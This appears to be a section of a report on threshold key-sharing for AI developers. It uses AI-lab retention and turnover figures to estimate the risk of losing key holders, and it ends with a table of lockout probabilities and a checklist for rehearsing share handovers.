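Dataconomy reports that, in a study by the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If five key holders left independently at those rates, the chance of losing at least one within two years would be 67% at Anthropic's rate and 86% at OpenAI's. The chance of losing three or more, which would leave a 3-of-5 group that never changed its shares with too few holders to approve anything, would be 6% and 20%. Experienced staff may stay longer than new hires, but the figures don't count people who change jobs within the company.

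Newer data are consistent with this. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from the firm Zeki on 20,900 researchers and engineers. In 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 such people for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. These ratios depend on growth as well as departures, but combining them with growth rates gives an estimate of departures alone. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year, so roughly a fifth as many people leave each year as were on staff at its start. The same calculation for Anthropic, which grew by 152% a year, gives about 7%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022.

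Departures are easiest to handle when they are independent, but people in this industry often leave together. Nolan describes four senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, leaving in August 2026 to start a company together. Two colleagues of the Nobel laureate John Jumper followed him to Anthropic that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that several people left Thinking Machines Lab within days of each other in January, and Axios reported in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) that four of the lab's co-founders had left within a year.

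Dismissals can come in groups too. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, as Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, while the researchers said it had put corporate interests before safety. Nothing suggests that they held key shares. But if a developer needed three of its five holders to use a key and dismissed three of them, it would need help from one of them, so it should redistribute the shares before the dismissals.

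Posts also change hands quickly. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026 after two years in the job and that the company named an interim successor. Seven months earlier, SiliconANGLE (2025) had reported that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded that team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this, but both sides agree that senior staff in different subject areas now do the work. Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* describes 2025 layoffs in the security group that guarded OpenAI's proprietary information, such as model weights.

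The bodies that approve releases have changed too. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. When OpenAI restructured that October, two state attorneys general secured the power for the committee to halt releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, reports that the committee's chair has testified to two formal delays and that two new directors have joined the boards of both the company and the nonprofit that oversees it. By September 2026, OpenAI had not named a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board, which the agreements require within a year of the restructuring.

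Most of the evidence on governance concerns OpenAI, perhaps because reporters and campaigners watch it most closely, but it does show the risk of tying key shares to job titles. In May 2026, OpenAI listed the offices that may propose changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, including the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the chief information security officer. If a developer had given each office a share, turnover in the head of safety systems post alone would have forced one redistribution within about two months, and another when a permanent head replaced the interim one.

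### Spare holders and rehearsals

A group's spare holders are those beyond the threshold, so a 3-of-5 key has two. At OpenAI's retention rate, about 5% of holders would leave each quarter. If another 5% are ill, travelling or switching phones when the key is needed, and the group changes its shares only once a quarter, each share may have about a 10% chance of being unavailable.

| Rule | Spare holders | Chance of a lockout | Old shares that must go at each change |
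|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-4 | 1 | 5.2% | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 0.9% | 3 |
| 3-of-6 | 3 | 0.13% | 4 |
| 3-of-7 | 4 | 0.02% | 5 |
| 5-of-9 | 4 | 0.09% | 5 |

Each extra spare also adds one more share that a thief could target and that must be erased correctly. Two spares seem enough for a developer that redistributes within days of every departure. A developer that takes months, or loses people at OpenAI's rate, should keep three. Choosing the right holders matters more than the number of spares, because neither two nor three helps much if the holders are friends from one team who may leave together.

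A developer could use this checklist:

- Under a 3-of-5 rule, choose no more than two holders from any one team, so that a team that leaves together can neither open the key nor lock everyone else out.
- Fill an empty place within a month, and sooner if only one spare remains.
- Every quarter, rehearse a full handover with a worthless test key and include somebody who has never held a share.
- During a rehearsal, have one sender disappear halfway, another send a false subshare, and another publish one commitment too many. The phones should reject the last two.
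- Cancel one rehearsal after the receipts arrive, and check that the old test shares still work.
- Restore a phone from its backup and see whether an erased test share comes back.
- Once a year, have every holder help decrypt a random test file under the real wrapping key, without ever assembling that key.
- Time how long it takes to gather three holders and three directors' signatures without warning. If that is longer than the shortest notice period in any holder's contract, change the contract or add a holder.
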